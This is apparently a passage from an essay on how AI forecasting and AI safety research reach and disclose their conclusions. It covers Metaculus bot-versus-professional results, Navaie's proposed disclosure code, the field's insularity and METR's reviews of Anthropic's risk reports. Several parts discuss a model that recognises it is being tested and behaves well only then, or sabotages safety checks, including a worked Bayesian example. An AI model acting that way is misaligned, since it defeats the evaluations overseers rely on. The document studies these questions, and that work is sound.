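The forecasting platform Metaculus meets the objection about the frozen opponent because it runs seasonal contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. Ben Wilson reported on the spring contest in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) and on the summer contest in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December. The table shows the bot team's score against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals won.

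| Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −11.3 | −8.9 | −17.7 | −20.0 | −1.25 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far from statistically significant. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus for the claim that professionals lead "by a large margin", but these results make that claim out of date. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. The professional team's results fit "equals" better than "beats".

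Parity between AI and human teams is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was only that AI would not pull ahead. AI should catch up whether or not human teams are near the limit of what anyone can know, so catching up barely favours either view. The next few seasons will be more informative, because AI should level off if human teams are near the limit and keep improving if they aren't. Several clear wins by the bots would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor, while a long tie would count only modestly in their favour, because Alexander had conceded that there might be little room for improvement.

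That test requires the two camps to agree in advance on what counts as "simple" software. Narayanan and Kapoor consider skill with tools, including AI, part of human ability. If the professionals may consult the bots, they should nearly always do at least as well, and the prediction becomes almost impossible to refute.

The forecaster de Neufville has already changed his mind. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026 he wrote that they had come close, and disclosed that he had been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. That work may have influenced him, but the Metaculus scores, which do not depend on his opinion, also support his new view.

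### How typical the two camps are

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that they are at the sceptical end of a spectrum. They say the effect they expect AI to have on jobs is towards the high end of economists' forecasts in the field. The forecasting panel described earlier gives them some support, since its experts on average expected AI's impact by 2040 to be about that of electricity, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will be more important than any earlier technology, which would be well above that average. But Narayanan and Kapoor may expect AI to take longer than that to match electricity's impact, so the average expert may be somewhere between them and *AI 2027*.

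Readers can also accept only part of either view. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a person can consistently accept one and doubt the other. Someone might expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and still worry that a company could lose control of a powerful system.

The two clusters of experts in Field's 2025 survey resemble the two camps. But most of the experts surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence, while Narayanan and Kapoor know the main arguments for AI catastrophe and have published reasons for rejecting them. Many of the unworried experts may not have encountered those arguments, so explaining the concepts might change more minds among them than it did among the essayists. Testing this would require an experiment, since a survey cannot show whether unfamiliarity causes the lack of worry.

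People inside the debate can be wrong about how common their views are, as the most worried participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were. Alexander had read Narayanan and Kapoor's essay closely but still misjudged which questions mattered to them. A small team's statement can also hide a wide range of opinion. The core team of CRUX disclosed a sceptical position, but the 12 collaborators' estimates of the chance that an agent would write an acceptable paper ranged from 10% or less to 95%.

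## A proposed code of disclosure for AI safety research

The CRUX team decided for itself which of its leanings to disclose. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a common standard, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). Most AI research shows what a system can do, and a good average score is enough. A safety researcher often has to show that a system will not do something, even rarely, and the system may behave better during tests than afterwards. Navaie thinks the field's usual practices, such as relying on one team's experiments, are too weak for such claims. The code is meant to leave a record that outsiders can check and dispute, not to certify any system as safe.

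### Eight principles and a score

For each principle, a reviewer gives a paper 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if the paper fully meets the requirement, and chooses the lower score when in doubt. The last column shows the average scores of eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023 that Navaie audited.

| Principle | Requirement for a score of 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
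| Transparency | Enough code, data and test material for outsiders to examine, or a documented reason for withholding it | 0.63 |
| Full reporting | Failures reported beside successes, funding and conflicts declared, a public way to correct errors | 0.00 |
| Claims in proportion to evidence | Clear measures and baselines, with at least one check of robustness | 1.00 |
| Independent verification | Replication or structured attack by another team, or a release package designed for one | 0.63 |
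| Lasting materials | Versioned files with a permanent address, a licence and someone to maintain them | 0.38 |
| Red-teaming | A stated threat, systematic attempts to make the system fail, and a report of how they went | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty accounting | A register of assumptions and unknowns, a statement of the remaining risk and what would refute it, and calibration or sensitivity checks where they apply | 0.00 |
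| Decision relevance | Clear limits on what the result implies, and guidance on when to rely on it | 1.00 |

The code's requirements increase with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work only need to label their conjectures, keep a simple uncertainty register and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model has to satisfy all eight principles.

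Three of the principles come closest to structured reflexivity. Under the transparency principle, researchers should preregister their hypotheses and release their materials before publication. The scoring rules are looser, because a paper can earn a 2 for transparency by releasing enough material, even if it includes no dated prediction.

Under red-teaming, Navaie says researchers should publish critiques beside the main paper. But the score depends on how well they attacked the system, so a team could test a model thoroughly without questioning its own interpretation of the results. Navaie's first list of principles includes routines for exposing bias, such as appointing devil's advocates, under the eighth principle, "epistemic hygiene". The scoring rules rename that principle "decision relevance" and omit the routines. Nemeth's experiments suggest that omitting devil's advocates, at least,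 matters little.

Uncertainty accounting, which Navaie calls "reflexive", involves the most self-examination of the eight principles. Researchers keep a register of what they assume and do not know, quantify these where they can, and update the register as evidence arrives. In the blackmail dispute, the worried researcher would have to list the assumption that few harmless models give way under such pressure, and name a result that would refute it. That would help a reader judge the likelihood ratio, but the reader would still not know whether the researcher had started at 10% or 50%, because none of the principles calls for stating a prior.

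### Secrets and box-ticking

Some material is dangerous to publish, and companies want to keep some of it from competitors. Navaie therefore lets researchers choose among four levels of disclosure:

- **Level 0:** the materials are public.
- **Level 1:** they are public, but without sensitive details such as attack prompts, and the authors log the reason.
- **Level 2:** vetted outsiders can examine the sensitive material under agreed terms.
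- **Level 3:** the authors announce the restriction and the reason for it now, and release the material later.

For each restriction, the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert sign a public log entry that lists the kinds of material withheld and a date for reconsidering the decision. Anyone may contest the decision, and a new committee with at least half new members then reviews it.

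Navaie also expects people to game any checklist that carries rewards, and proposes seven safeguards. Conferences and funders would audit randomly chosen papers, and a lottery would decide which important claims another team has to verify. Authors would publish digital fingerprints of their files, so that nobody could quietly replace them, and run a public channel for reporting errors. They would also log every restriction, include minimum details in red-team reports and disclose any access to models or data that outsiders lack. Navaie concedes that a rich organisation could still produce convincing but hollow paperwork. These safeguards suit files and experiments better than beliefs, because an auditor can check whether the code runs but could judge a stated prior only from a long record of scored forecasts.

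A laboratory that adopted the code alone would take on burdens that its competitors did not. Navaie therefore proposes that conferences require the code, regulators refer to it, and funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.

### What the audits measured

In a published pilot, Navaie alone coded ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Nine discussed the remaining risk or uncertainty in more than boilerplate terms, four reported worst-case results, and only one met the standard for openness. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification is 0% to 28%, which does not account for errors in Navaie's coding. A preregistered study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way.

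The second piece is the audit of eight papers, which Navaie chose as illustrations and mostly scored alone. A second coder scored three of them, and the two coders agreed on 83% of the 24 scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79, which is good but based on only those three papers.

All eight papers scored zero on uncertainty accounting. Navaie reconciles this with the pilot by saying that authors admit limitations in prose but do not keep a structured register. That explanation is doubtful because, under the scoring rules, an unstructured discussion of uncertainty should earn a 1. Either the older papers in the audit were worse than those in the pilot, or the two sets were coded to different standards. Navaie also describes independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, although three of the four groups averaged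 between 0.75 and 1.

Both exercises measured what papers contain. A researcher could misjudge the model despite filling in an excellent register, or judge it well without writing anything down. Navaie accepts that nobody knows whether papers with higher scores hold up better, and calls the code a proposal rather than a validated intervention. One planned test would compare matched papers on whether others could replicate them. In another, a conference or funder would adopt the code for one group of projects and compare them with a control group.

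### Who does the research

A code applied paper by paper does little to correct an assumption that everyone shares. If every author who studies scheming discloses a 50% prior, readers learn something useful about the field, but none of those authors has a reason to challenge the figure, and a reviewer from the same circle may not notice it. On this argument, the mix of people in a field matters more than what each of them discloses.

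Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how small that circle is. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Training programmes for new researchers depend on a few donors with ties to effective altruism, and many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area work, live and socialise together. Critics fear that this lets a few ideas dominate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, "misguided" and traced it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Because the article criticises that funder's network, this funding gives readers little reason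 to discount the criticism.

Researchers had practical reasons for leaving the journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, since overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT, and online forums can offer quicker and more detailed criticism. But most of the people criticising one another on those forums belong to the same community, so the worry about shared assumptions remains.

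Other critics argue that the field's priorities reflect its membership. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. About 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment or control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not.

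A different mix of people would therefore probably produce a different list of priorities, but the survey cannot show which list is better. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% might still worry most about misinformation, so the 3% does not estimate how many researchers take the risk seriously. Fewer than one in twelve of those invited completed the survey, and most respondents do not specialise in these dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues have a standpoint too. They criticise an earlier survey whose organisers focus on existential risk, but they call that risk speculative and present their own result as a corrective.

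Discipline seems to affect researchers' methods more than their estimates of danger. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines least and favoured studies of human participants less strongly than social researchers did. But the disciplines largely agreed on the severity of four risks, including human extinction. Most participants came through a single interdisciplinary conference, so the field as a whole may be more divided. One interviewee avoided human studies because she expected her theoretical colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research. A statement of identity could do real harm to a researcher in her position.

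Bringing in outsiders doesn't guarantee better judgment either. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mixed superforecasters with experts, and the two groups hardly converged. Insiders can also be more accurate than outsiders. The tournament's experts underestimated AI progress, but by less than the superforecasters did. The tournament's clearest gain came from pooling many people's forecasts, so a field might benefit most from outsiders by combining their estimates with insiders' estimates.

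### An evaluator inside the company

A company can also let outsiders examine its claims. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The evidence came partly from a small staff survey with coarse answer options, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original review beside an updated one so readers could see what had changed.

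The dispute over the August 2026 report concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and described it as more likely too high than too low, though a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Readers of the public version could not tell whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3.

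METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could challenge the report because it had seen far more than the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They read the private report and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, though they did not ask to use those models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. It did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

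METR could not share most of this. It published its estimate of the acceleration alongside the review, but with heavy redactions. According to METR, Anthropic redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say when a redaction affected its conclusions, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The arrangement resembles levels 1 and 2 of Navaie's scheme, except that Anthropic made the redactions itself, while Navaie would leave them to a committee with independent members.

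Terms of access differ between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. METR stated such terms at the top of the reviews it published in October and November 2026, which lets readers judge how much weight to give an agreement between evaluator and company.

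Outside challenge produced the figure of 1.97, which readers would not have learned from a declaration of Anthropic's interests. Nobody can yet say whose description of the speed-up was more accurate. METR is not a complete outsider, since its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, as Transformer points out, so it may share some of Anthropic's assumptions. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, METR's finding deserves more weight than the same finding from people who had predicted it.

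### A disclosure for one disputed test

The numbers in the following example are invented, but the kind of dispute is real. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company gives a model 1,000 simulated work tasks, each with an opportunity to sabotage the company's safety checks. Graders find no sabotage, and the researcher concludes that the model is probably safe, meaning that it would not sabotage such checks in real work. A critic thinks the model detected that it was being tested.

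| Line | What the researcher writes | Whether the practice has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% that the model is dangerous, recorded before the test | Dated predictions prevent later adjustment. No experiment appears to show that readers use an author's prior correctly. |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.42, because 40% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones would pass. The estimate falls to 10%. | Partly. Students who imagined the opposite result judged evidence more evenly, but nobody measured their accuracy. |
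| Worldview | Behaviour in simulated work predicts behaviour in real work. Dangerous models reveal themselves in small ways first. | No |
| Interests | The employer sells the model, the researcher owns shares, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. | Yes, for money, with poor results: advisers exaggerated more and readers corrected too little. |
| What would change the estimate | A repeat with tasks copied from real work. Sabotage would raise the estimate to 56%, and a second pass would lower it to 4%. | Partly. Opponents in joint experiments have used this step, but people often misjudge what will move them. |
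| Best opposing case, approved by the critic | The model has probably read about such tests, so 90% of dangerous models would pass. The ratio is 0.95 and the estimate should be 19%. | Partly. Sincere dissent beat role-played dissent in the laboratory, but the critic's approval is an untested addition. |

The researcher's prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 40/95 gives odds of about 0.11, or a probability of about 10%. For the repeat test, the researcher assumes that graders would find sabotage by 60% of the dangerous models that had passed the first test, and would wrongly report it for 5% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then 12 if the graders find sabotage and 0.42 if they don't.

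Under Navaie's rules, the researcher would earn credit for the assumptions, the interests and the result that would refute the claim, but none for the prior or the opposing case. Those two lines provide much of the disclosure's value to a reader. Someone who starts at 50% can move to 30% using the researcher's ratio or to 49% using the critic's, and can see that the two disagree about how often a dangerous model would recognise the test.

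The critic should also give figures for the repeat test before anyone runs it. Suppose the critic expects 90% of dangerous models to pass that test as well. A pass would lower the critic's estimate from 19% to 18% and the researcher's from 10% to 4%, while a failure would raise them to 32% and 56%. Either result would widen their disagreement. They would do better to first measure how often the model can tell copied tasks from real ones.
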